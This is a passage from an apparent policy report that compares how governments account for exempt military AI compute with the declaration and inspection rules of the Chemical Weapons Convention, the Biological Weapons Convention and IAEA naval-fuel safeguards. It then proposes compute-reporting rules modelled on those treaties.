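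These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Horowitz is writing about who is responsible for a decision and EPIC about what that person has to do before making it. A commander can be fully accountable for an AI system without having to fill in a form that anyone outside the chain of command will read. On records, EPIC's criticism is stronger for now, because NSPM-11 removed a known reporting procedure and left its replacement to a CNSS policy that is not public. If that policy has an inventory and a waiver procedure like those in M-25-21, much of the criticism would no longer apply.

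Contracts may provide some of the missing records. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements. A contract can require a company to document its tests and report changes to a model, but the agency would receive those documents as a customer and might have no reason to share them.

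### An inventory of systems without their compute

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a cybersecurity memorandum issued a week after NSPM-11, does require an inventory of national security systems. Each agency must update its inventory every year and make it available to the director of the National Security Agency. The inventory must include at least the agency's total number of information systems, how many are national security systems, and how many are not.

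The amount of compute does not affect these numbers. The cluster of 25,000 H100s in the earlier examples might still count as one system if an agency doubled it, and a small classified email server could also count as one.

The inventory covers systems that an agency owns or operates, so rented compute may not appear at all. The part of NSPM-12 on emergency security orders expressly extends to systems that someone else operates for an agency, but the inventory clause lacks that wording. Nguyen notes that the government did not build the computing infrastructure it relies on for AI, so the inventory could leave out a large share of the compute it uses.

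The director of the National Security Agency can ask agencies for more information if the director's cybersecurity work requires it. That could include the size of a cluster, for example to assess how attractive it would be to an attacker. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) can also issue binding directives on the security of these systems. Its members represent the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Agency and the Office of Management and Budget. Most of them come from organisations that run the systems, so the committee is useful for coordination but is not an independent reviewer.

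NSPM-12 also shows that agencies do not always agree on which systems to count as national security systems. It requires a working group to settle how civilian agencies identify and list them. The result affects AI oversight because a system that moves into this category can leave the public inventory under M-25-21.

The government may have better information about compute in a roadmap that NSPM-11 required officials to draw up within 90 days. The roadmap was to set out how to give national security agencies enough access to advanced computing, including new high-security AI facilities. To write it, officials would have to estimate how much compute the agencies need, but a plan for buying capacity would not record how the agencies later used it.

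The table compares the main procedures.

| Procedure | Who decides | What they file | Who can object | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU defence or research exclusion | The developer or user | Nothing | The Commission or a national authority, if it learns of the case | None scheduled |
| EU claim that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses no systemic risk | The Commission | The provider files a notification with its arguments | The provider, in the EU courts | No fixed date |
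| Korean defence exclusion (draft decree) | The decree defines the tasks; the ministry's summary names no official for individual systems | The summary mentions no filing | The science ministry, by investigating | The summary mentions none |
| American civilian waiver under M-25-21 | The agency's chief AI officer | A written determination, a report to OMB and a public summary | No formal route, but OMB and the public can see the reasons | The officer can revoke it at any time |
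| American contract exception under NSPM-11 | The agency head | A written report to two presidential advisers | No formal route | It expires within a year |

### Inspectors general and Congress

Inspectors general are auditors who work inside American agencies and have a legal right to see those agencies' records. The Defense Department's inspector general could check how many AI chips the department had bought, what it used them for, and whether its waiver reports were complete. No general rule requires an inspector general to count compute, so someone would have to choose to audit it.

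The Secretary of Defense can stop an audit that requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or certain other national security information. Congress must then be told, and the Secretary must explain the decision to it. Inspectors general also depend on the president for their jobs. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

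Federal law also requires an annual independent evaluation of each agency's information security. For national security systems, only an organisation chosen by the agency head can carry it out. These evaluations test whether systems are secure, so an evaluator could give a cluster the highest rating without asking what model its owner was training.

Congressional committees can see more, because they approve the money. By law, intelligence agencies must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, and some committees receive classified budget documents. A committee can roughly estimate compute from spending. If an installed H100 costs $40,000, a budget of $1 billion pays for 25,000 of them, the size of the cluster in the earlier examples. The estimate is harder to make if the agency rents chips as part of a larger cloud contract, and the budget would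 not show how much of the capacity went to training.

Congress could ask each agency for the missing figures, which are its number of chips and the size of its largest training run. It could do this through the annual defence authorisation act, which often includes reporting requirements and which both Nguyen and Horowitz see as a chance for more oversight of military AI. The agencies' answers could go into a classified annex.

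### Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

Britain has no AI law with a compute threshold, so its intelligence agencies and armed forces do not need an exemption from one. It does have an independent inspector of secret work, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge who reviews how public bodies use surveillance powers such as intercepting communications and hacking devices. The Commissioner can demand documents and access to the systems that hold them, and publishes an annual report after the Prime Minister has removed any passages that would harm national security.

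The Commissioner's office could come across AI training through its work on bulk personal datasets, which contain information about many people, most of them of no interest to the intelligence agencies. Parliament relaxed the rules in 2024 for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly because the agencies wanted to use them to train machine-learning models. A judge from the Commissioner's office still has to approve categories of these datasets, and the agencies must renew the approval every year.

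An inspector who knew a model's parameter count and the size of its training data could estimate its training compute with the formula given earlier. But the Commissioner has no duty to do this, and the inspection would be about privacy. A military model trained on satellite images or engine data would normally fall outside the Commissioner's work, even if it took far more compute than one trained on personal data. The Prime Minister can direct the Commissioner to review other intelligence activities, including those of the armed forces, but not military AI in general.

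Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies' spending, policies and operations. It could ask what they spend on AI chips and cloud services, although ministers can withhold some sensitive information. The Prime Minister can also remove material from the committee's reports before publication. Asterisks mark the removals, so readers may be able to tell that a report originally gave a figure for an agency's spending, but not what the figure was.

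## Chemical and biological treaties: permitted uses within declared limits

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government may make nerve agents for defence research, but it must declare how much it makes and let international inspectors check. The convention, in force since 1997, bans all chemical weapons but permits small amounts of the same chemicals because armies use them to test gas masks and medical researchers use them to develop antidotes. A chemical declaration gives both the purpose and the quantity, whereas an American agency's AI inventory describes each use but not how much compute it takes.

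The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty and carries out the inspections. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, describes the treaty's three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. Chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3 can contribute to weapons but have more legitimate uses. Industry makes those on Schedule 3 in large quantities.

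### What a state may make

The Schedule 1 rules are in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, which appears in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A state may make, hold or use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts those purposes justify. Protective purposes involve defence against chemical weapons, such as testing masks and detectors.

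A state can have no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time. It can also acquire no more than one tonne in a year, whether by making them, receiving them from another state or taking them from old weapons stocks. The annual limit prevents a state from making a tonne, using it up and making another in the same year.

Production normally takes place at one site, the single small-scale facility. Its equipment must work in batches rather than continuously. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may have a combined volume of no more than 500 litres. The annex also allows some production elsewhere:

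| Site | Permitted purposes | Limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four | The state's overall ceiling of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Further approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

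The exemption for small laboratories does not cover defence work. A university can make 60 g of a nerve agent to study antidotes without telling the OPCW, but a defence laboratory that wants 60 g to test masks must make it at a declared site. The EU AI Act, by contrast, exempts systems with a military purpose, whatever their size.

The annex does not limit the number of small laboratories. Twenty of them making 90 g each would produce 1.8 kg without the OPCW being told. The state would still have to count that amount towards its one-tonne limit, but no inspector would check the total.

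### Notices, declarations and inspections

The state must notify OPCW at least 180 days before a new single small-scale facility opens or an existing one is changed. For a new facility, it must send the precise location, a technical description, detailed diagrams and an inventory of equipment. Similar rules apply to the sites limited to 10 kg, and the state must say which of them is for protective work.

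Each facility then needs two declarations a year. The first is due at least 90 days before the year begins and covers the chemicals the state expects to make there, the quantities and the purposes. The second is due within 90 days after the year ends. For every Schedule 1 chemical, it gives the amounts made, used, received, shipped and stored, and the purpose of any use. It also lists the ingredients used in production that appear in any of the three schedules.

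States can send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other parties to the treaty, and recipients cannot pass them on to a third country. Both governments must notify OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer. In 1999 the parties relaxed this rule for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in medical diagnosis. Governments must still notify OPCW of shipments of 5 milligrams or less for that purpose, but can do so as late as the time of transfer.

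Declared facilities are open to inspection and to monitoring by on-site instruments. The frequency of inspections depends on the risk posed by the chemicals and the facility. At the single small-scale facility, inspectors must verify that the state has declared its quantities correctly and stayed within the one-tonne limit. At the 10 kg sites, they must also verify that the facility makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that the amounts fit the declared purpose, and that nobody has diverted any material.

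The parties can add chemicals to Schedule 1, as they did in 2019 with the Novichok nerve agents. OPCW (2020) explained in its guidance that the existing declaration rules apply to newly listed chemicals. A compute law could likewise separate its threshold from its reporting rules, so that changing the threshold would not reopen debate about what developers must report.

### Managed access

A military laboratory may contain secrets unrelated to the treaty. The state and the OPCW must therefore conclude an agreement on detailed inspection procedures before a new facility opens. National officials also accompany the inspectors. India's National Authority CWC, for example, requires its escort officers to protect a facility's confidential information.

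Under managed access, the host limits what inspectors see but must still help them confirm that it is complying. The fullest version is in Part X of the Verification Annex, which covers challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that one state can demand in another. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it denies full access to an object or room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object or room has no connection with the suspected violation.

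The host can also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. An inspector can then learn that a room contains no trace of sarin without learning what the laboratory does there.

According to OPCW, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the organisation runs exercises to prepare for one. An inspection would be hard to block, because once requested it goes ahead unless three quarters of OPCW's Executive Council vote against it. The rules for resolving a serious accusation against a reluctant host have been in force for almost thirty years but have never been used in a real case.

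### A defence laboratory and its sarin

Suppose a defence ministry plans to open its country's single small-scale facility on 1 July 2028, to test masks and detectors against sarin. It must declare the site by early January and conclude an agreement with OPCW before work begins. At the initial inspection, the inspectors verify the description of the site and the size of the reaction vessels. By early October the ministry declares its plans for 2029, and by the end of March 2030 it declares what it did that year:

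| Sarin in 2029 | Amount |
|---|---|
| In store on 1 January | 0.5 kg |
| Made during the year | + 3.0 kg |
| Used to test masks and detectors | − 2.6 kg |
| Shipped to another declared site in the country | − 0.2 kg |
| In store on 31 December | 0.7 kg |

Inspectors who measured the store at the end of the year should find 0.7 kg. If they found only 0.4 kg, the ministry would have to account for the missing 0.3 kg. The inspectors could also compare the 3 kg of production with the ingredients declared for it, and the shipment with the other site's receipts.

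The 2.6 kg used in tests is the hardest entry to verify, because that sarin no longer exists. A dishonest ministry could use 2.3 kg, hide 300 g and report that it used 2.6 kg. But it would need test records that matched the false figure, and it would have to hide the sarin where inspectors did not look.

The inspectors do not need to know how well the masks worked or how the detectors were designed, so the ministry can seek to withhold that information. If it later sent 100 g of the chemical to an ally, both countries would have to give the OPCW 30 days' notice.

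Some governments also report domestically. British law requires ministers to report to Parliament each year on declarations, inspections and licensing. One such report is the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

### Declared and undeclared programmes

OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that had declared by 31 March 2026 that they expected to produce Schedule 1 chemicals during the year. The treaty has 193 parties (TASS, *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*). The 24 include the United States, China, India, Pakistan and Iran, so military rivals have all accepted a rule that requires them to tell an international body where they make these chemicals. The list counts states, some of which may have more than one facility.

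The OPCW publishes the date each state filed its declarations, but not their contents. Outsiders can therefore see who has not reported, which they cannot do under the EU AI Act's exclusions. Belgium, Finland and Serbia missed the October 2025 deadline for their Schedule 1 plans. States are more often late with declarations of past activity, which cover all three schedules and other chemical plants. For 2024, 21 of the 90 states with something to declare filed late.

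The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, an average of about 170 a year. Schedule 1 facilities account for only part of that total, which covers every kind of declared chemical site.

Inspections of declared sites are poor at finding undeclared ones. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and by January 2016 OPCW had verified the destruction of all of Syria's declared chemical weapons, but it could never verify that the declaration was complete. It later documented numerous chemical attacks, some of which it attributed to Syrian armed forces. Syria's authorities cooperated with OPCW in searching for the rest of the programme only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction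 of 42 munitions in Syria in August 2026.

The same statement accuses Russia of repeatedly using Novichok agents, including in the 2018 attack in England that led to Dawn Sturgess's death. Russia denies this. Russia is not among the 24 states on the OPCW's list, so if the accusation is true, the agents may have come from a source that routine inspections never reached.

### Biodefence forms without inspectors

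The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also permits defensive work. It bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no protective, medical or other peaceful justification, but it sets no numerical limits. A weight limit would make little sense, because a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a very small sample.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has 189 parties and no counterpart to the OPCW. A support unit with four posts helps with meetings and paperwork. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025), the parties agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year through confidence-building measures. The forms cover research centres, national biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants, relevant laws and past weapons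 or defence programmes. The biodefence questions cover details such as funding, contractors and laboratory space, which describe a programme's capacity better than its output.

Nobody verifies the answers states give in their returns. Each return is due by 15 April and covers the previous calendar year, though the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* says late returns are accepted, as they are much better than none. The unit lists the states that have filed, but it publishes a return only if the state consents, according to its *CBM Report Submissions*.

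Participation has improved. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, counts 106 returns in 2023, the first year with more than 100, and 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, the support unit had received 108 returns, from 57% of the parties, and expected a new record.

The forms are less useful than these numbers suggest. Guthrie reports broad agreement that they lack enough detail to assess whether a state is complying. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, also point to doubts about the returns' accuracy and completeness, limited access to many of them and a shortage of analysis. More demanding forms might help, but Guthrie notes that fewer states might then file them.

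Another benefit, in his view, is that a government has to find out what its own laboratories are doing before it can fill in the forms, and ministries that rarely talk to each other have to share information. A similar form for compute would be useful for the same reason. American agencies have no general duty to add up the chips they use, so even an unverified declaration would require someone to count them.

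The parties have been negotiating improvements since 2023 and decide by consensus. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that their annual meeting in December 2025 ended on its first day after they failed to agree on a programme of work. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August 2026 delegates provisionally agreed to the section on the forms and to most of a list of verification topics for later discussion. They had not settled whether any verification arrangements could be legally binding. The working group's last session is due in December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

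### A chemical-style limit for compute

The Schedule 1 rules could be adapted for governments' exempt compute as follows:

| Schedule 1 rule | Possible rule for exempt compute |
|---|---|
| Four permitted purposes | Defence, national security and scientific research |
| One tonne held, and one tonne acquired in a year | A cap on chips held, and another on operations performed in a year |
| No declaration below 100 g a year, except for defence work | No declaration below a set number of operations a year, except for defence work |
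| One main facility and a few smaller ones | Named clusters for all exempt training above the floor |
| Yearly declarations of plans and results | Yearly declarations of chips, large training runs and their purposes |

A cap on chips alone would limit the rate of computation but not the total. At 40% utilisation, the cluster of 25,000 H100s from the earlier examples would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in four years without the government buying another chip.

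The floor has a similar problem. A laboratory with 1,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 289 days at 40% utilisation, even though it looks small beside a commercial cluster. The floor would have to be about 800 chips to keep a year's work below that threshold, or about 530 at 60% utilisation. Defining the floor in operations would be simpler. The law would have to add up operations by model as well as by site, because otherwise five laboratories could take turns training the same model and each stay below the floor.

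The chemical ceiling is 10,000 times the chemical floor, a ratio that would not suit compute. If the floor were 1,000 H100s, the ceiling would be 10 million, a hundred times the number xAI had in Memphis in July 2024. If the ceiling were 100,000 H100s, the floor would be ten, and many university departments would have to file declarations.

Named sites would be the most useful part to copy. Erben and colleagues found that operators cannot easily separate different kinds of work on shared machines. If all large defence runs had to take place on named clusters, running one anywhere else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to divide one machine's work between exempt and regulated uses. However, ministries could no longer rent whatever commercial capacity was free for these runs. Some would also object to disclosing the locations, though many of the same governments already disclose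 those of their nerve-agent laboratories.

### Consumable chemicals and reusable chips

The reaction vessel is the closest equivalent of a chip in the Schedule 1 rules. Both are reusable equipment that inspectors can count or measure, so limits on capacity transfer well from chemistry to compute.

The yearly accounts transfer much less well to compute. Sarin is used up, so the amount left in store is evidence of how much the laboratory used. Nuclear safeguards account for uranium and plutonium in a similar way. But a cluster that starts the year with 25,000 working chips will have about 25,000 at the end however many defence models its ministry trained, so counting the chips would not show how much they were used.

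Each hour of chip time can be used only once, so an operator could declare how it spent every hour, and the hours would have to add up. But computation leaves no material for inspectors to weigh. Electricity records might show that the chips were busy in March without showing whether they were used to train a model or forecast the weather, and the operator itself keeps the records of which programs ran.

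Inspectors also have no equivalent of a chemical sample for chips. A vessel that held a nerve agent may retain traces after the laboratory switches to another product, and inspectors can test for those traces without learning anything else. When a cluster switches from a military model to a civilian one, the new data overwrites the old in the chips' memory. The operator may have kept logs or copies of the model, but these could reveal far more to an inspector than whether a declared limit had been broken.

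A trained model is also harder to track than a chemical agent. When the defence laboratory ships 200 g of sarin, its store falls by 200 g. A ministry that sends a trained model to a contractor or an ally still has the original, so a year-end inventory would not show whether it had shared the model. A rule requiring 30 days' notice of transfers would therefore depend almost entirely on the sender's honesty.

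A ceiling would also restrict legitimate use of compute more than it restricts legitimate use of Schedule 1 chemicals. Those chemicals have so few peaceful uses that a limit of one tonne hardly affects industry, whereas scientists and public services have many ordinary uses for AI chips. In this respect, chips are more like the general-purpose chemical plants that the treaty also covers. The UK government (2016) explains that certain plants making unlisted organic chemicals must be declared and can be inspected because of their "versatile production capabilities". The treaty does not cap what these plants produce for peaceful purposes. A similar rule for compute would require owners to declare large clusters because of what the machines could do, even if the owners claimed an exempt purpose.

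## Nuclear safeguards: material withdrawn for military use

Nuclear safeguards are the accounts, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a country is not diverting nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons. The country reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where, and inspectors compare those reports with what they find. A country can withdraw material from inspection altogether for some military purposes, provided it keeps reporting the amount, whereas under the chemical treaty inspectors keep visiting a declared defence laboratory.

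The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful activities. Their safeguards agreements follow a 1972 IAEA template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). Paragraph 14 of the template became Article 14 in the agreements of Australia and South Korea.

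### What paragraph 14 requires

The NPT bans these countries from making nuclear weapons but does not ban every military use of nuclear material. Paragraph 14 covers the permitted uses, and the usual example is fuel for a submarine's reactor. The country itself decides to use the material this way, but it must tell the IAEA about the activity and give two assurances. The first is that the military use will not break an earlier promise, such as one made to the supplier, to keep the material for peaceful purposes. The second is that nobody will use the material for nuclear weapons while safeguards are suspended.

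The country and the IAEA must also agree on an arrangement that suspends safeguards only while the material is in the military activity. The arrangement must identify, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances when safeguards will not apply. A navy may not know decades ahead when it will refuel a submarine, so the arrangement can refer to an event instead of a date. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

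During the suspension, the country must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of its unsafeguarded material, and of any exports of it. Composition matters because uranium is easier to use in weapons when it contains a larger share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium enriched to 4% is ordinary power-station fuel, but a tonne enriched to 93% would be enough for dozens of weapons. The country reports its material as a national total, so a country with six submarines could comply without disclosing how much fuel each one carries.

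The country may keep almost everything else secret. The IAEA's agreement covers timing, procedures and reporting, and cannot involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Inspectors therefore have no right under this paragraph to learn how the reactor works or where the submarine is. The IAEA cannot use an objection to the military purpose as grounds for refusal, but it can withhold its agreement until the country offers better reporting.

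A country using paragraph 14 has to negotiate before withdrawing nuclear material and then report the quantity withdrawn for as long as the exemption lasts, whereas a company relying on the EU AI Act's military exclusion does not have to do either.

The template does not define when material enters the military activity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) treats this as a separate issue. If the activity begins when a factory starts making submarine fuel, the factory's work is also exempt from inspection, but if it begins only when the fuel is inside the reactor, inspectors can follow the uranium almost to the dockside.

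### Exemptions for small and special quantities

Paragraphs 36 to 38 cover exemptions for material that matters too little to justify inspection. The country must request each exemption, and the IAEA must grant it if the material qualifies. Paragraph 36 covers three cases: gram quantities used as sensors in instruments, recoverable material in non-nuclear products such as alloys and ceramics, and plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238, which gives off too much heat to be practical in a weapon.

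Paragraph 37 exempts other material up to national limits. The strictest is one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the uranium weighted by its enrichment:

uranium enriched to 20% or more: counted weight = weight × enrichment

uranium enriched to less than 20%: counted weight = weight × 5 × enrichment²

A country would reach the one-kilogram limit with 1 kg of plutonium, about 1.1 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, or 80 kg of uranium enriched to 5%. The two formulas give the same result at exactly 20% enrichment, so a country gains nothing by keeping its uranium just below that level. Separate limits apply to less sensitive material, including 10 tonnes of natural uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, can raise the limits, but any increase must apply equally to every country.

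Under paragraph 38, a country that wants to process or store exempted material together with safeguarded material must arrange for safeguards to apply to the exempted material again. Otherwise it could mix the two and claim that any material inspectors found missing was exempt.

A compute rule could copy this design more easily than the chemical treaty's floor for small laboratories, because the nuclear limit covers everything exempt in the country at one time, so splitting material among many sites does not get around it. Chips could also be weighted simply, using H100-equivalents, which express their performance as a number of Nvidia H100s. A ministry could then exempt a few new chips or many old ones. Any exempt chips it connected to a regulated cluster for a training run would lose their exemption.

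### Three countries seeking arrangements

No country has concluded an arrangement under paragraph 14, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Canada planned to buy nuclear-powered submarines in the 1980s but dropped the idea. In November 2026, three countries were in talks with the IAEA.

Australia's case comes from AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States, under which it will replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones carrying conventional weapons. According to Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, the three governments' cooperation agreement forbids the transfer of nuclear material to Australia until its Article 14 arrangement is in place. Australia therefore has a strong reason to finish the arrangement, because it cannot get the submarines without it.

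Australia reported in *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) that in June 2026 the talks were still about basic matters, including the structure of the "material balance area", the unit for which the IAEA accounts for material entering and leaving. Inspectors had already visited relevant places and taken environmental samples there under Australia's Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access.

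The IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024) records that Brazil told the agency in December 2021 that it wanted to start talks. The relevant provision is Article 13 of Brazil's safeguards agreement, which also includes Argentina and the two countries' joint inspection agency. A working paper on the United Nations website says Brazil first proposed "special procedures" for the naval fuel. That phrase suggests continued but different checks, whereas paragraph 14 refers to not applying safeguards at all. How much the results will differ depends on texts that are still unfinished.

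South Korea formally notified the IAEA in September 2026 that it intended to consult on a safeguards arrangement, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026), and held its first technical meeting with the agency on 8 October. It wants to launch a nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s. A South Korean official told the Korea JoongAng Daily that the country in effect needed an arrangement before it could obtain fuel, because Washington would not supply a country that had failed to satisfy the IAEA.

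| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 14 | Article 13, "special procedures" | Article 14 |
| Source of the fuel | Britain and the United States, inside sealed reactor units | Uranium that Brazil enriches itself | Made in South Korea from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20% |
| Position in November 2026 | No arrangement; talks continue | No arrangement; talks continue | No arrangement; technical talks planned throughout 2027 |

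The source of the fuel affects how much inspectors can check without learning military secrets. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or make fuel for its submarine programme, so an inspector could confirm that a welded reactor unit is intact without knowing its design. South Korea and Brazil will handle uranium in a form that could be diverted, at more sites and for longer. However, they plan to use low-enriched fuel, whereas British and American submarines run on highly enriched uranium, which could be used in a weapon without further enrichment.

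### Who has to agree, and other objections

China objects to how the IAEA is negotiating. At the Board meeting on 18 November 2026, China's ambassador, Li Song, said that the Board and all member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's submarine fuel, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. He also called American cooperation with South Korea the second case, after AUKUS, of nuclear material being transferred for non-peaceful purposes.

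The AUKUS governments answered the same argument in September in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). They argued that the IAEA's statute allows it to negotiate directly and in confidence with each country. They added that the NPT permits transfers at any level of enrichment, provided the transfers are not for weapons and meet the relevant safeguards obligations, and that the Board will receive Australia's finished arrangement "for appropriate action".

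Paragraph 14 requires agreement "with the Agency" without specifying whether this means the IAEA's staff or its Board, and "appropriate action" could mean a vote to approve the arrangement or only a decision to take note of it. China's proposal goes further than paragraph 14, which does not give every member state a say. But the AUKUS governments' promise to send the document to the Board does not establish that the Board could reject it.

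Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, is more concerned about precedent. He argued in InDepthNews in November 2025 that whatever Australia and Brazil obtain will affect every later country that wants naval reactors, and he named Japan and South Korea as candidates. South Korea gave its notice less than a year later. Rauf also objects that inspectors lose continuity of knowledge, their unbroken record of where the material is and what has happened to it. A reported total cannot restore that record because the country itself supplies the figure.

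The AUKUS governments argue that a "one size fits all" standard would not work because countries' programmes differ so much (*Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna). The technical details in the table above support this argument, but they do not rebut Rauf's point about the minimum that every country should report. That minimum could be the same for a sealed reactor and a domestic fuel factory.

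Iran shows how a government could misuse the naval argument. The Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reports that Iran says it needs its enriched uranium, including stocks at 60%, to design and power nuclear ships and submarines. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg at 60% before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Under the weighting in paragraph 37, that counts as 264 kg. The limit is one kilogram, so only paragraph 14 could release the uranium from inspection.

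Saying that uranium is for submarines does not suspend safeguards. Iran has no paragraph 14 arrangement, so its material remains subject to inspection, even though inspectors cannot reach most of it. The IAEA (2026) told Iran in January that it could not rule out diversion without declarations and access. By November, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, four Western governments were warning that inspectors had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched stockpile for about 18 months. The paragraph 14 procedure at least makes it possible to distinguish an agreed exemption from a refusal to cooperate.

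### The American national security exclusion

The United States did not have to accept safeguards, because the NPT recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. It offered to accept them anyway, partly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Its agreement, in force since 1980, opens civil facilities to the IAEA but excludes those associated with activities of "direct national security significance". Its Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, also excludes access to such activities and to related places and information.

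The United States decides what falls within this exclusion. It gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities and can later remove any of them, and the IAEA chooses which listed facilities to inspect. The agreement does not require the United States to report how much material its excluded facilities hold. A non-nuclear country that withdraws a few hundred kilograms of uranium for submarines must therefore tell the IAEA more about its military material than the United States must, even though the United States has the world's largest nuclear navy.

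Despite the exclusion, the United States and Britain must report transfers of nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons and, under their Additional Protocols, exports of certain equipment (IAEA, 2023). When the United States transfers a submarine to Australia with fuel in its reactor, it must report the transfer to the IAEA even though the fuel was military from the start.

The United States has also published some military totals voluntarily. In 2012 its Energy Department put the government's plutonium stock at 95.4 tonnes as of September 2009, including plutonium in weapons. This is a useful counterexample to the objection, which governments often raise, that an aggregate figure would expose secret programmes. But the figure was three years old when it appeared, and the United States had been producing plutonium since the 1940s, so rivals learned little from it about current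 US plans. A current count of military AI chips would be more sensitive, because the number can double within a year or two.

### Paragraph 14 applied to compute

Suppose a country has declared all its large clusters to an international inspectorate. From January to December, its defence ministry withdraws 10,000 of the 25,000 H100s in the earlier examples. Under a rule copied from paragraph 14, the ministry would report the number and type of chips, when the withdrawal starts and the date or event that will end it, but not what it ran on the chips.

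| Report | What an inspector would learn | What an inspector would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and composition | 10,000 H100s are outside inspection | Whether they are training one large model, running many small ones or standing idle |
| Period | The longest time the ministry could use them | How long it did use them |
| Exports | Whether any of the chips have left the country | Whether an ally or contractor is using them over a network |
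| Return | Whether 10,000 working H100s are back | Which models the ministry trained and who has copies |

The number of chips withdrawn and the length of the withdrawal limit how much computation the ministry could do. If that limit were below a legal threshold, the withdrawal alone could not hide a run above the threshold. Here the limit would be well above the EU's threshold, so the inspector could say only that such a run was possible.

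Even this limited knowledge depends on a complete inventory. The IAEA builds a single national inventory from a country's initial report on all nuclear material subject to safeguards, so it can subtract each withdrawal from a known total. No country has such an inventory of AI chips, so a ministry could report withdrawing 10,000 chips and use another 10,000 that it had never declared.

The rule for re-entry would need more change than the rule for withdrawal. A submarine reactor consumes part of the uranium-235 in its fuel, so the composition of the returned fuel is evidence of how much the reactor ran. Chips come back unchanged and provide no such evidence. The ministry could withdraw the chips for five weeks, train and keep a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and return every chip on time without causing a discrepancy in the inspector's accounts.

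A similar arrangement for compute would therefore have to track the model as well as the chips. The ministry could notify regulators when a model trained on withdrawn compute first went to a civilian user, just as safeguards resume when uranium returns to peaceful use. The notice would give regulators the earlier record they lack when a firm sells a former military model under the EU AI Act. An inspector could not easily detect a missing notice, but could compare the size of a newly released civilian model with the developer's declared compute and ask about any compute the declaration doesn't account for.

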